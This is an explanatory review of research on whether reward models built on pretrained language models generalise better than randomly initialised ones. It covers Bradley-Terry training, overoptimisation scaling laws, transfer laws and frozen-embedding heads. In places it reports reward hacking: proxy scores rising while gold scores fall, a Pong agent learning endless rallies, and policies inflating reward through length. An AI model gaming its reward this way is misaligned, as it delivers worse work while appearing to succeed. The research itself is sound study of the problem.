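# Whether reward models built on pretrained language models generalise better than reward models trained from scratch

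## What a reward model is and where its weights start

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to be higher for responses people prefer. Its main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores instead of further human judgements, which saves a lot of labour. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human judgements for a task on which the language model made two million scored attempts.

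People have judged almost none of the responses that a reward model scores, so its value depends on how well it generalises. Almost all current reward models start from the weights of a language model pretrained on a large body of text. Testing directly whether this makes them generalise better would require comparing them with reward models that start from random weights, which few researchers now train.

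### Preference data, the reward head and the loss

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person, or a model standing in for one, preferred. The format varies. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, and let them choose one, declare a tie or decline to compare. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four pieces of text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to make the choices, which gave them 100,000 labelled pairs and a known true score for every response.

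Human labels are noisy, so no reward model can predict them perfectly, whatever weights it starts from. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the most positive of four continuations of a story, two hired labellers agreed 38 per cent of the time, and two of the researchers agreed about 62 per cent of the time. Random picks would agree 25 per cent of the time.

The network itself is a language model with a different last layer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, divide a language model into a backbone, which turns a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) into a vector called the hidden representation, and a matrix that converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. A reward model keeps the backbone and has a reward head in place of the matrix:

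r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

Here h(x, y) is the hidden representation of prompt x followed by response y, and u is a vector of weights, usually random at first. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Designs differ in small ways; *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), for instance, pools the last hidden states before applying the head. The head is a very small part of the model. The hidden vector in the reward model of Ziegler and colleagues had 1,280 entries, so a linear head added about 1,280 weights to a language model with 774 million, or roughly two millionths of the network.

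Training usually minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. The model makes the probability that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives A a probability of 0.73 and B a probability of 0.27. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 for either choice. Training pushes on the score difference in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the person rejected (0.27 if they chose A, 0.73 if they chose B), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly and with confidence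 hardly change the model.

Because only differences enter the formula, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have given the same result. Researchers therefore have to choose the zero point. Gao and colleagues, for example, shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial language model's responses averaged zero.

The loss also does not determine how the model scores responses outside the training pairs. Many scoring functions fit the same few thousand comparisons but disagree on other inputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) attributes misgeneralisation, meaning wrong rewards for inputs absent from training, to scarce feedback combined with a flexible function. It treats reward learning as Bayesian estimation, in which the feedback supplies the likelihood and the various forms of regularisation act as a prior over the network's parameters. The starting checkpoint,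 the set of weights from which reward-model training begins, plausibly acts like a prior too. A short training run on little data leaves the weights fairly close to their starting values, so those values influence which of the fitting functions training produces.

### The possible starts

The first deep reward models began from random weights and learned from preference data alone. For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a network with two layers of 64 units; for Atari games, they fed four consecutive screen images through four small convolutional layers. (They describe "pretraining" the Atari reward model, but by this they mean 200 passes over the first comparisons before the game-playing agent starts to learn.) The method worked well on the robots. With 700 human comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips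 from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Atari was harder; even with 5,500 human comparisons, results varied by game, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the true reward functions in the robot tasks were all second-degree polynomials of the network's inputs. A small network could therefore learn them from a few hundred clips without any prior knowledge. Judging text is harder, because a network with random weights would have to use preference labels to learn what words mean before it could tell a good summary from a bad one.

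Ziegler and colleagues give essentially that reason for the change of practice. The reward model "needs to understand language", they write, so they built it by adding a randomly initialised linear layer to GPT-2, a language model pretrained on web text. They then trained it with a single pass through the human labels to avoid overfitting. With 5,000 comparisons, the resulting system wrote continuations that labellers preferred to those of the untuned language model 88 per cent of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86 per cent when it was vivid description. The paper doesn't include a reward model trained from random weights, so its results show that the pretrained start was sufficient for these tasks, but not how much of the success came from it. Where the paper uses the phrase "from scratch" in its advice on retraining reward models, the retrained model still gets a new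 linear layer on the same pretrained network.

Later papers give the same reason more confidently. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* asserts that reward models always require a pretrained base, since judging responses takes comprehensive language ability. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that the space of possible texts is so complex that only pretraining on large amounts of text yields a good initial representation of it. Both arguments are plausible, since fine-tuning a pretrained model had often beaten training from random weights on other language tasks, but neither rests on measurements of reward models.

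An experiment can also keep random weights frozen and use them only to supply features. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models for an agent in a 3D console game. One version took its inputs from the agent's own network. The control took them from a randomly initialised linear encoder that supplied random projections of each moment of play, which implies that the encoder stayed untrained and only the layers above it learned. A network trained from scratch can adapt its features to the preference data, so beating frozen random features is easier than beating such a network and should not count as the same evidence.

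Other reward models start from weights that have had more than ordinary pretraining. In their main comparisons, Razin and colleagues started from six instruction-tuned models (pretrained models trained further to answer requests) of one to eight billion parameters. Such a model has often been through preference training already, and it may carry over judgements much like those the reward model is about to learn. Any advantage over a plain pretrained start could then come entirely from those earlier preferences rather than from a better grasp of language. Another option is to add a pretraining stage designed for reward modelling before training on human labels. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, and applies the term "non-pre-trained" to reward models that lack only this extra stage, including ones built on ordinary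 pretrained language models.

### Three measures of generalisation

The simplest measure is accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Razin and colleagues define it as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with half credit for ties, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

Out-of-distribution accuracy is calculated with the same formula, but on pairs whose prompts or responses differ in kind from those in the preference data. The kind of difference matters a good deal, so a claim that one reward model generalises better out of distribution is incomplete unless it specifies that difference. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested them on paraphrased and translated versions of its responses and on mathematics and programming problems.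 They compared ordinary reward models, which have a head, with "implicit" ones, which have no head and score a response by how much more probable the trained language model makes it than a reference model does. Both kinds started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same data with the same loss. The models with a head tended to be more accurate on the held-out and reworded pairs, while the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code.

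The remaining measure is whether using the reward model leads to better responses. People can use it to pick the highest-scoring of n sampled responses to a prompt, which is called best-of-n, or to train a policy, the language model that writes the responses, by reinforcement learning on the scores. In both cases, something other than the reward model has to judge the responses.

Gao and colleagues had such a judge in their gold reward model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, optimised against a proxy, and watched the gold score. At first both scores rose. Past a certain point the proxy score went on rising while the gold score fell, an effect known as overoptimisation or reward hacking. For best-of-n the gold score followed

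R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected responses have moved from what the initial policy would write. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. The divergence can be computed exactly as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The researchers settled on the formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at 60,000, so it passed a genuine test of prediction. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different equation, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

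Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data reached higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. All of them started from pretrained GPT-3 models, so the experiments measure the effect of size and data given pretraining but do not test pretraining itself. They do show that, at least in 2022, starting from a pretrained model did not remove the need for a few thousand labels. Adding labels beyond that brings slow returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that a law in the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fit well. That quantity grows by only about 40 per cent when the number of comparisons grows five-hundredfold.

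### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

Accuracy is an average over pairs of responses, whereas optimisation selects the response with the highest score. Suppose a reward model ranks 99 of 100 candidate responses perfectly but puts the worst one at the top. It gets only the 99 pairs containing that response wrong, out of 4,950, so its accuracy is 98 per cent, yet best-of-100 sampling from these candidates always selects the worst response.

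Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, harder optimisation would raise the gold score by less than the proxy score but would never lower the gold score. In their experiments the gold score did fall, so either the noise was not of this kind or the proxies were systematically wrong about the responses that optimisation finds.

The pairs may also differ from the responses the reward model has to score in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks contain a fixed set of responses, while in RLHF the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, so benchmark accuracy can mislead when the two differ. The policy also keeps changing as it trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true goal,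 and an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the held-out pairs and the best-of-n candidates came from the same initial policy, and they found what they call weak evidence that two reward models with equal held-out loss hold up equally well under optimisation.

Recent tests show that a reward model's accuracy on standard benchmarks can be only loosely related to the quality of the policies trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight reward models, classed as strong, whose accuracy on the benchmark ran from 55.5 to 68.5 per cent. Policies trained on them with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best of these came from the least accurate reward model. Differences that small may be chance, but the policies showed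 no visible improvement across a thirteen-point range of reward-model accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) examined generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of using a reward head. The correlation between their accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies was between 0.22 and 0.38 on three benchmarks, and it rose above 0.92 for a stricter score that also checks the logic of the written judgement. On one of the benchmarks the accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 per cent, and a range that narrow would lower the correlation anyway. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy the "proxy gap" and reports a narrower gap for its own benchmark, whose scores track the results of best-of-n and PPO more closely than those of other benchmarks do.

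Measuring the final policy has its own weakness, because the result depends on the judge. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the trained system's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. The system had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the post. Copying keeps a summary accurate and is quick to check, and the researchers suspected that this was why their labellers had rewarded it.

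## Comparisons with models that start from random weights

A direct test would train two copies of the same transformer, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights, on the same text preferences and compare them on the same held-out pairs. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such study, though one may exist. Without such a study, the case for starting from pretrained weights is indirect. The experiments that include a random start either change other things along with the weights or measure something other than preferences about text.

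Recent papers mostly assume that a reward model starts from pretrained weights. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), which examines how reward models come to prefer harmful answers, includes an instruction-tuned starting point in its definition of a reward model. Even the phrase "from scratch" does not reliably mean random weights. *Libra* (2025) takes the results of one 32-billion-parameter reward model as a sign of "the potential of training RM from scratch", but that model started from pretrained weights and only skipped a stage of supervised training on other models' outputs. The "non-pre-trained" baseline of Dou and colleagues could be misread in the same way.

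Perhaps nobody runs the test because everybody reasonably expects the randomly initialised copy to do badly. But without it, we don't know how large pretraining's advantage is or how fast it shrinks as labels accumulate.

### Three text encoders for scoring summaries

The closest thing to a test on text is *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), in which Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one summary by a person and four by machines, and five crowd workers rated each summary on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, training on about 1,600 summaries and testing on a fifth of the data each time.

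Their main design used a text encoder to turn the article and the summary into vectors, which a small network with one hidden layer then converted into a score. One encoder was BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words. The researchers kept it frozen because they thought the dataset was too small for fine-tuning. The alternatives were a convolutional network feeding a recurrent one (CNN-RNN), and a recurrent network that took as input several kinds of average over the word vectors in each sentence (PMeans-RNN). These recurrent and convolutional layers were trained on the ratings alone. However, their inputs were GloVe vectors, which represent single words and are pretrained on a large body of text, so even the least pretrained models started with some information about word meanings.

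The table gives the rank correlation between each reward model's scores and the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All six models were trained on pairs of summaries with a Bradley-Terry loss.

| Encoder | Pretrained part | Small network on top | Similarity formula on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-RNN (CNN alone in the formula) | word vectors | 0.318 | 0.396 |
| PMeans-RNN (PMeans alone in the formula) | word vectors | 0.354 | 0.370 |
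| BERT | whole encoder, frozen | 0.505 | 0.325 |

With the small network on top, BERT did clearly better than the other encoders, and the difference was statistically significant. BERT also did best when the models were trained on the ratings as numbers instead of as pairs (0.487 against 0.313 and 0.311). All the encoders used the same ratings, splits and loss, but they differed in architecture and size, and the hidden layer above BERT had 1,024 units against 100 for the others. BERT's size and the wider layer presumably helped it, while freezing it presumably hurt, since the other encoders could adapt to the ratings. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to pretraining.

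The last column shows that pretraining did not help in every setup. For these results, Böhm and colleagues replaced the small network with a formula that rewards a summary for containing sentences similar to those in the article and penalises it for containing sentences similar to each other. BERT came last, even with a trainable layer between it and the formula. Apparently, a formula that uses only the angle between two sentence vectors misses most of the information about quality in BERT's vectors, while a small trained network can extract it. BERT's vectors also did not do well without any training on ratings. Scoring a summary by how close its BERT vector was to that of a human-written reference gave a correlation of 0.312, about the same as BLEU, a much older metric that counts overlapping phrases. In this experiment, the pretrained representation was useful only when combined with human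 labels and a suitable layer to read it.

The test summaries came from the same summarisation systems as the training summaries, so these results cover held-out data but not new kinds of data. The researchers also trained summarisers only on the best BERT-based reward model, so it is unclear whether the gap between encoders would have carried over to the final summaries. BERT is also much smaller than the language models now used as starting checkpoints, so the gap measured in 2019 is a poor estimate of the gap today.

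### Agent features against random projections

Jelley and colleagues (2024) also varied the number of comparisons in their console-game experiment, which gives some idea of how the advantage changes with more labels. The agent, a transformer with 103 million parameters, had to run from one of four starting points to one particular jump pad out of three, which takes about ten seconds. It had first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, and then 300 selected runs that reached a pad.

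The researchers recorded 2,400 runs by this agent, 1,000 for training reward models and 1,400 for testing them. A fixed rule supplied the preferences. It ranked runs that reached the target pad above runs that reached another pad, and ranked runs that reached no pad last. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher. The labels therefore had none of the noise that human judges introduce.

One type of reward model passed each run through the frozen agent and used the 1,024 numbers that the agent's transformer produced at each time step. The control used 512 numbers per frame, computed by multiplying the frame's pixels by a fixed random matrix. Both types fed these features into a small trainable network of the same design, trained with the same loss, runs and settings.

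Reward models built on the agent's features were more accurate at every number of comparisons, up to about 500,000, where they reached 100 per cent. They passed 90 per cent with about 100 comparisons, which the researchers estimate a person could label in under an hour. Those 100 comparisons may have covered very few runs, since 15 runs make 105 pairs. Even when trained with the 100-comparison reward model, the agent learned to reach the left-hand pad consistently.

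The random-projection models varied a lot between training runs. With more comparisons, their accuracy generally rose when the target was the left-hand pad, but fell to about 20 per cent, far worse than guessing, when it was the right-hand pad. Jelley and colleagues suggest that an imbalance in the data caused this. Of the runs that reached the right-hand pad, 84 per cent began at a single starting point, so a reward model could have learned to favour short runs from there instead of runs to the correct pad. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the test runs came from the same agent and shared the imbalance, so a shortcut that fitted the training pairs should have fitted most of the test pairs too.

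The result is good evidence that features learned by imitation help to predict preferences. It is much weaker evidence about random starts, because frozen random projections can't learn features as a network trained from scratch can. The agent's features also had an advantage unrelated to what the agent had learned, since each one summarised 32 frames, about three seconds of play, while each random vector described a single frame. The same transformer with random weights would have been a fairer control if frozen, and fairer still if trained on the preferences. With that training, it might well have caught up before 500,000 comparisons.

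The paper has a cleaner comparison, but of agents rather than reward models. The researchers trained the same 103-million-parameter transformer from random weights on the 300 selected runs. It failed to reach any pad about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for the pretrained agent. When the pretrained agent missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it sometimes turned round and tried again, while the agent without pretraining kept running into the wall. None of the 300 runs showed such a recovery. The observation is anecdotal, as the researchers say, but it is an example of pretraining helping in a situation that the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

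They then trained reward models for the random-start agents and continued with reinforcement learning. The pretrained agent did better than the matching random-start agent when the target was the left-hand pad and worse when it was the right-hand pad. The agent and the reward model changed together, and the results were noisy, so the comparison is weak evidence about either one.

### Warm starts in simulated control

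Reward models for simulated robots are small, and many still start from random weights, as Christiano and colleagues' did. Some researchers give the network a little training before using any preference labels, which is called a "warm start". Comparing the same network with and without a warm start avoids the differences in architecture that make the summary and game experiments harder to interpret.

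Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, collected 50,000 steps of random behaviour, labelled every step with the lowest possible reward and trained the reward model on them. They tested four learning algorithms on nine tasks, with and without this method, using the same number of preference labels in each case. The method significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 comparisons and never significantly harmed either. But the agent also trained on these steps before preference labelling began. On a walking task that used numerical ratings instead of preferences, removing either the reward model's early training or the agent's made the results worse, so the reward model's early training does not by itself explain the 23 improvements.

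The gain from a warm start can also depend on how the system handles wrong labels. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first trained the reward model to predict an exploration bonus, which is high for states far from those the agent has already visited, and then trained it on preferences with a known share of wrong labels. On a walking task with 30 per cent of labels wrong, this warm start raised the average return from 457 to 741 when the system also screened out or reversed suspicious labels, but only from 431 to 483 when it did not. The screening compares each label with the reward model's prediction, so a better initial model should make fewer mistakes about which labels to trust. On a button-pressing task with 10 per cent of labels wrong and no screening, the warm start made no difference. Each average comes from five runs, with standard deviations between 139 and 190 on the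 walking task, so the smaller gain there may be chance. The warm start also let the agent keep its earlier estimates of future reward, which it would otherwise have reset, so the reward model was not the only difference between the conditions.

A small experiment in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) suggests another reason why random weights do badly. On grids of 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares, a network with random weights scored some squares higher than others, in a pattern that changed with the random seed. Agents did much better when the initial pattern happened to point towards the goal. The researchers then trained the network, before it saw any preferences, to give the same score to every square the agent had visited. Over three runs on the smaller grid, results were steadier and better than with standard random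 starts, even though a constant score contains no information about the goal. Some of the benefit of a better start may therefore come from removing arbitrary differences in the initial scores, and a comparison between pretrained and random weights would have to separate that from the benefit of prior knowledge.

### What pretraining is worth in data

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) carefully compares transformers with and without pretraining, but the task is predicting computer code. Hernandez and colleagues trained some models on Python from random weights, and pretrained others of the same sizes on ordinary text before fine-tuning them on Python. They varied model size and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude each, and trained every model until its loss on held-out Python stopped improving.

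To express the benefit in units of data, they asked how much additional Python a random-start model of the same size would need to match the pretrained model's loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed a power law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

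For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is roughly 142 million characters. By this formula, pretraining was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model had. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 from their measured curves for the same case, so the formula should be trusted for little more than the order of magnitude.

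The multiplier falls quickly as data accumulate, from 475 to about 72 with ten times as much Python. It rises to about 1,140 if the model is ten times larger and the amount of Python is unchanged, because a random-start model with little data soon stops benefiting from extra parameters, while a pretrained one keeps improving. If reward models behave similarly, training larger ones from scratch should be worthwhile only when labels are very plentiful.

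The pretraining material also mattered. When half of it was code in languages other than Python, the constants changed to k = 210,000 and α = 0.096, which gives a multiplier of about 1,800 for the same small model. To test whether Python already present in the ordinary text explained the earlier results, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3 per cent of the text. If hidden Python had been the explanation, the effective data should have doubled. They rose by a factor of 4.5, so most of the benefit must have come from other text.

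None of these numbers can be applied to reward models. A model fine-tuned on Python still predicts the next token, as it did in pretraining, and gets a training signal from every token. A reward model has a new output layer and a new objective, and each pair of full responses gives it only one training signal, which is the choice between them. Hernandez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their findings extend to supervised or reinforcement learning, though they mention human preferences about summaries as an example of expensive data for which such measurements would be useful. For a reward model, the effective data transferred would be the number of extra comparisons that a random-start network needs to match a pretrained one. Measuring this requires training reward models from random weights, and the search found no such training runs.

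A later paper puts a limit on what pretraining can replace. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted the fine-tuning loss of a model with 2.8 billion parameters with a formula of the form

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

where p is the number of pretraining tokens, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the loss that no model could avoid, and A, G, α and β are fitted constants, with α and β unrelated to the exponents in the earlier law. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero. G, the "transfer gap", stays, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce its effect. The paper concedes that other formulas might fit better. This one also has no finite value at p = 0, so it compares more pretraining with less and cannot describe a random start at all.

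### How many labels would make pretraining unnecessary

Models with about one million parameters did better from random weights than from pretrained ones once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The power law cannot predict this because D_T is always positive. For a model of that size with that much data, the law still predicts that pretraining helps as much as doubling the data. Hernandez and colleagues therefore apply the law only when a model has less than a tenth of the data it would need to come within one per cent of the best possible loss for its size.

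They call the harm "ossification", meaning that the pretrained weights act as a bad starting point from which the model can't fully recover. Some small pretrained models never caught up with models trained from random weights, even with 10 or 100 times the data needed to get within that one per cent. But the researchers had tuned their settings for training on text from random weights, not for fine-tuning. They acknowledge that better settings might have removed the problem and that large models might behave differently.

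Reward models for text are probably a long way from that point. They have billions of parameters, and the largest dataset in the recent scaling experiments on reward models held 300,000 comparisons. Each choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so the labels contain at most 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 6,000-word text file. A reward model that starts from random weights would have only these labels to guide it, whereas Hernandez and colleagues pretrained their text models on 24 billion characters.

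A reward model trained from random weights might predict a fair share of human preferences from surface features alone. People often prefer longer or more neatly formatted answers, and a network can learn to detect length or bullet points without learning what a sentence means. Such a model could therefore do passably on held-out pairs but fail badly on new kinds of answers, or under optimisation, where a policy would quickly learn to raise its reward through length alone. If so, held-out accuracy would understate what pretraining contributes. The missing comparison between pretrained and random-start reward models could check this prediction, and should therefore include out-of-distribution pairs.

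Labels from a language model cost far less than labels from people, and a reward model that starts from random weights might do well with enough of them. It would still depend indirectly on pretraining, because the labels would reflect a pretrained model's judgements.

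## The knowledge and representations a reward model inherits

Papers on reward models usually justify starting from a pretrained model by saying that judging text requires an understanding of language. This covers three separate claims. Pretrained weights may contain facts that the labels don't teach. A pretrained model may already compute features that track the quality of an answer. It may also represent text in a way that lets a preference learned on one kind of input carry over to another. Different experiments provide evidence on each claim, but nearly all of them start every reward model from pretrained weights, so they show what a reward model can draw on from those weights but not how well it would do without pretraining.

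### How much the labels can teach

A choice between two texts carries at most one bit of information, so the labels of 80,000 pairs hold at most 10 kilobytes. Other formats carry a little more. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers picked the best of four texts, which gives up to two bits per choice, so 60,000 of their judgements would hold at most 15 kilobytes.

Real labels carry less, because some of them are wrong. If a label is wrong with probability e, it gives

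I = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of information about the right answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, simulated error rates from 5 to 38 per cent, which they consider realistic for human labellers. A label carries 0.71 bits at 5 per cent and only 0.04 bits at 38 per cent, so 80,000 labels would hold somewhere between 0.4 and 7 kilobytes. (The formula treats every pair as equally error-prone. If the mistakes fall mostly on close calls, the labels carry somewhat more.)

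This is very little information compared with what a reward model has to know to judge answers. Picking out the author of a novel from 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, so a model could learn 8,000 such facts from 80,000 perfect labels, provided it learned nothing else from them, such as how polite or how long an answer should be.

But the bound applies only to the labels, and the responses contain information too. If one response names Mark Twain as the author of *Huckleberry Finn* and the other names Charles Dickens, the text has already narrowed the choice to two, and one bit settles it. More generally, the information that the trained weights W hold about the training data splits into two parts:

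I(W; X, Y) = I(W; X) + I(W; Y | X)

Here X stands for the prompts and responses and Y for the labels. Only the last term is limited to one bit per pair, so the weights could in principle absorb much more from the text. The Bradley-Terry loss does little to encourage this, since it depends only on telling preferred responses from rejected ones. Also training the network to predict the words of the responses would make use of the text, but that amounts to pretraining on a small corpus. At 300 tokens per response, 80,000 pairs contain 48 million tokens, or roughly 190 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues pretrained their text models on more than a hundred times as much.

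A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on how many bits a label carries. A reward model can learn from a label only facts that come up in the labelled pair, and new prompts will mostly involve other facts. For example, learning who wrote *Huckleberry Finn* doesn't make a network better at judging an answer about malaria. Those other facts have to come from a source other than the labels.

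Predicting preferences takes little knowledge on some datasets. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on pairs of replies from chat transcripts that people had rated. They compared these models with a simple rule that always picks the longer response or always the shorter, depending on which works better on the training data. On held-out English pairs, the reward model was right 68.4 per cent of the time and the rule 66.1 per cent. In Spanish the rule was slightly ahead, with 68.1 per cent against 67.8. The reward models had not simply learned the rule, since they agreed with it on only 72.6 per cent of the pairs. Still, a pretrained model and 22,000 English labels together gained only about two points over the rule, so held-out pairs like these are a poor test of how much a reward model benefits from knowledge.

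Work on a reward model for prompts with images comes closer to a test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding an image encoder to the layers of an existing text reward model, then training the combination on preferences about images. Keeping the text layers frozen generally improved accuracy, especially on tasks where the reward model had to judge language quality or draw on its knowledge. This would be expected if the text layers already held relevant knowledge that the image preferences could not replace. But those layers had also been through preference training on text, so the result cannot be attributed to pretraining alone.

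### Small heads on frozen language models

If a pretrained model already computes features that track quality, a small network trained on those features should predict preferences well from few labels, even if the language model stays frozen. Böhm and colleagues used a frozen BERT encoder in an early example of this design. Sun, Shen and Ton studied it with much larger language models. Their small reward model takes as input a frozen model's hidden representation of the prompt and response, which they call an embedding.

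The Bradley-Terry model works well for ranking players who meet many times. One public chatbot leaderboard, for example, collected about 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. Estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons. In preference data, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate each response's score separately. Reward models instead predict scores from features that responses share, much as a sports analyst might rate a new team from its line-up. On this account, reward modelling is possible only with good features.

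Sun and colleagues also prove that a network reading embeddings approaches the true preference probabilities as comparisons accumulate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the error shrinks as

n^(−s / (s + d))

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of entries in the embedding, and s is larger the smoother and more regular the true reward function is. For realistic embeddings this guarantees very little. With d = 2,048 and s = 4, halving the bound would take 2^513 times as much data. The proof also assumes that the true reward depends only on the embedding, so it takes for granted that the language model's features contain everything that matters. If small heads do well in practice, a likely reason is that preferences depend on only a few directions in the embedding, but this has to come from experiments.

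Their experiments included more than 12,000 runs with six language models, 5,000 to 40,000 labels, and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. A "golden" reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, as in the work of Gao and colleagues. The researchers used each small reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, which is fairly strong optimisation. The golden model generally scored these picks higher than the language model's ordinary responses. The method often failed when every training pair consisted of two middling responses to the same prompt, which suggests that good features are of limited use when the labels contain little contrast. The runs varied the language model, the loss, the labels and the way of pairing responses, but every embedding came from a pretrained network. Embeddings from an untrained transformer would have been an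 easy and informative control.

A follow-up, *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025), compared fine-tuned reward models with networks of fewer than 600,000 parameters trained on frozen embeddings from Gemma 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The small networks consistently beat fine-tuned reward models built on GPT-2, but Gemma 2B is larger and newer than GPT-2, so this is partly a comparison between the two language models. The more useful comparison is with reward models made by fine-tuning Gemma 2B itself through a small set of added weights. The two approaches did about equally well on harmlessness. On helpfulness the fine-tuned models did better, and they gained more from additional and cleaner labels. With few or very noisy labels, the small networks did as well or better. They also trained in about half a minute on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning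 took well over an hour on a graphics card.

These results suggest that most of the information a reward model needs to recognise harmful answers is already easy to read from the language model's last layer, while judging helpfulness benefits from changing the layers below. However, the golden reward model was presumably also built on a pretrained language model, so its preferences may be easier to read from another language model's features than human preferences are.

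*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) makes a similar comparison with 8,000 training pairs. On pairs from the same source as the training data, a reward model with a frozen backbone scored 62.2 per cent and a fully fine-tuned one scored 66.1. Guessing gives 50, so training only the head achieved about three quarters of the fine-tuned model's improvement over chance. On two out-of-distribution test sets, the frozen model scored 68.8 and 67.6 per cent, and the fine-tuned model scored 65.1 and 67.7. The frozen model therefore did better on one set and about equally well on the other. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning distorting the pretrained features, and adds that the fine-tuned model overtakes the frozen one with enough data.

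The idea that the body of the network generalises while the head is the weak point has also been used to argue for updating only the head during reinforcement learning. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes this argument, pointing out that the head's weights depend entirely on preference data, whereas the rest of the model has learned from a huge amount of text. The argument rests on earlier studies of retraining a network's last layer, most of them outside reward modelling.

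A reward head can also learn the wrong feature. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), one head trained on image captions learned to distinguish human-written text from model-written text. On a benchmark where models had written both responses, this feature favoured the worse one. A pretrained network already computes many features that happen to separate preferred from rejected responses in a given dataset, which speeds up learning misleading features as much as useful ones.

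### Features inside a preference model

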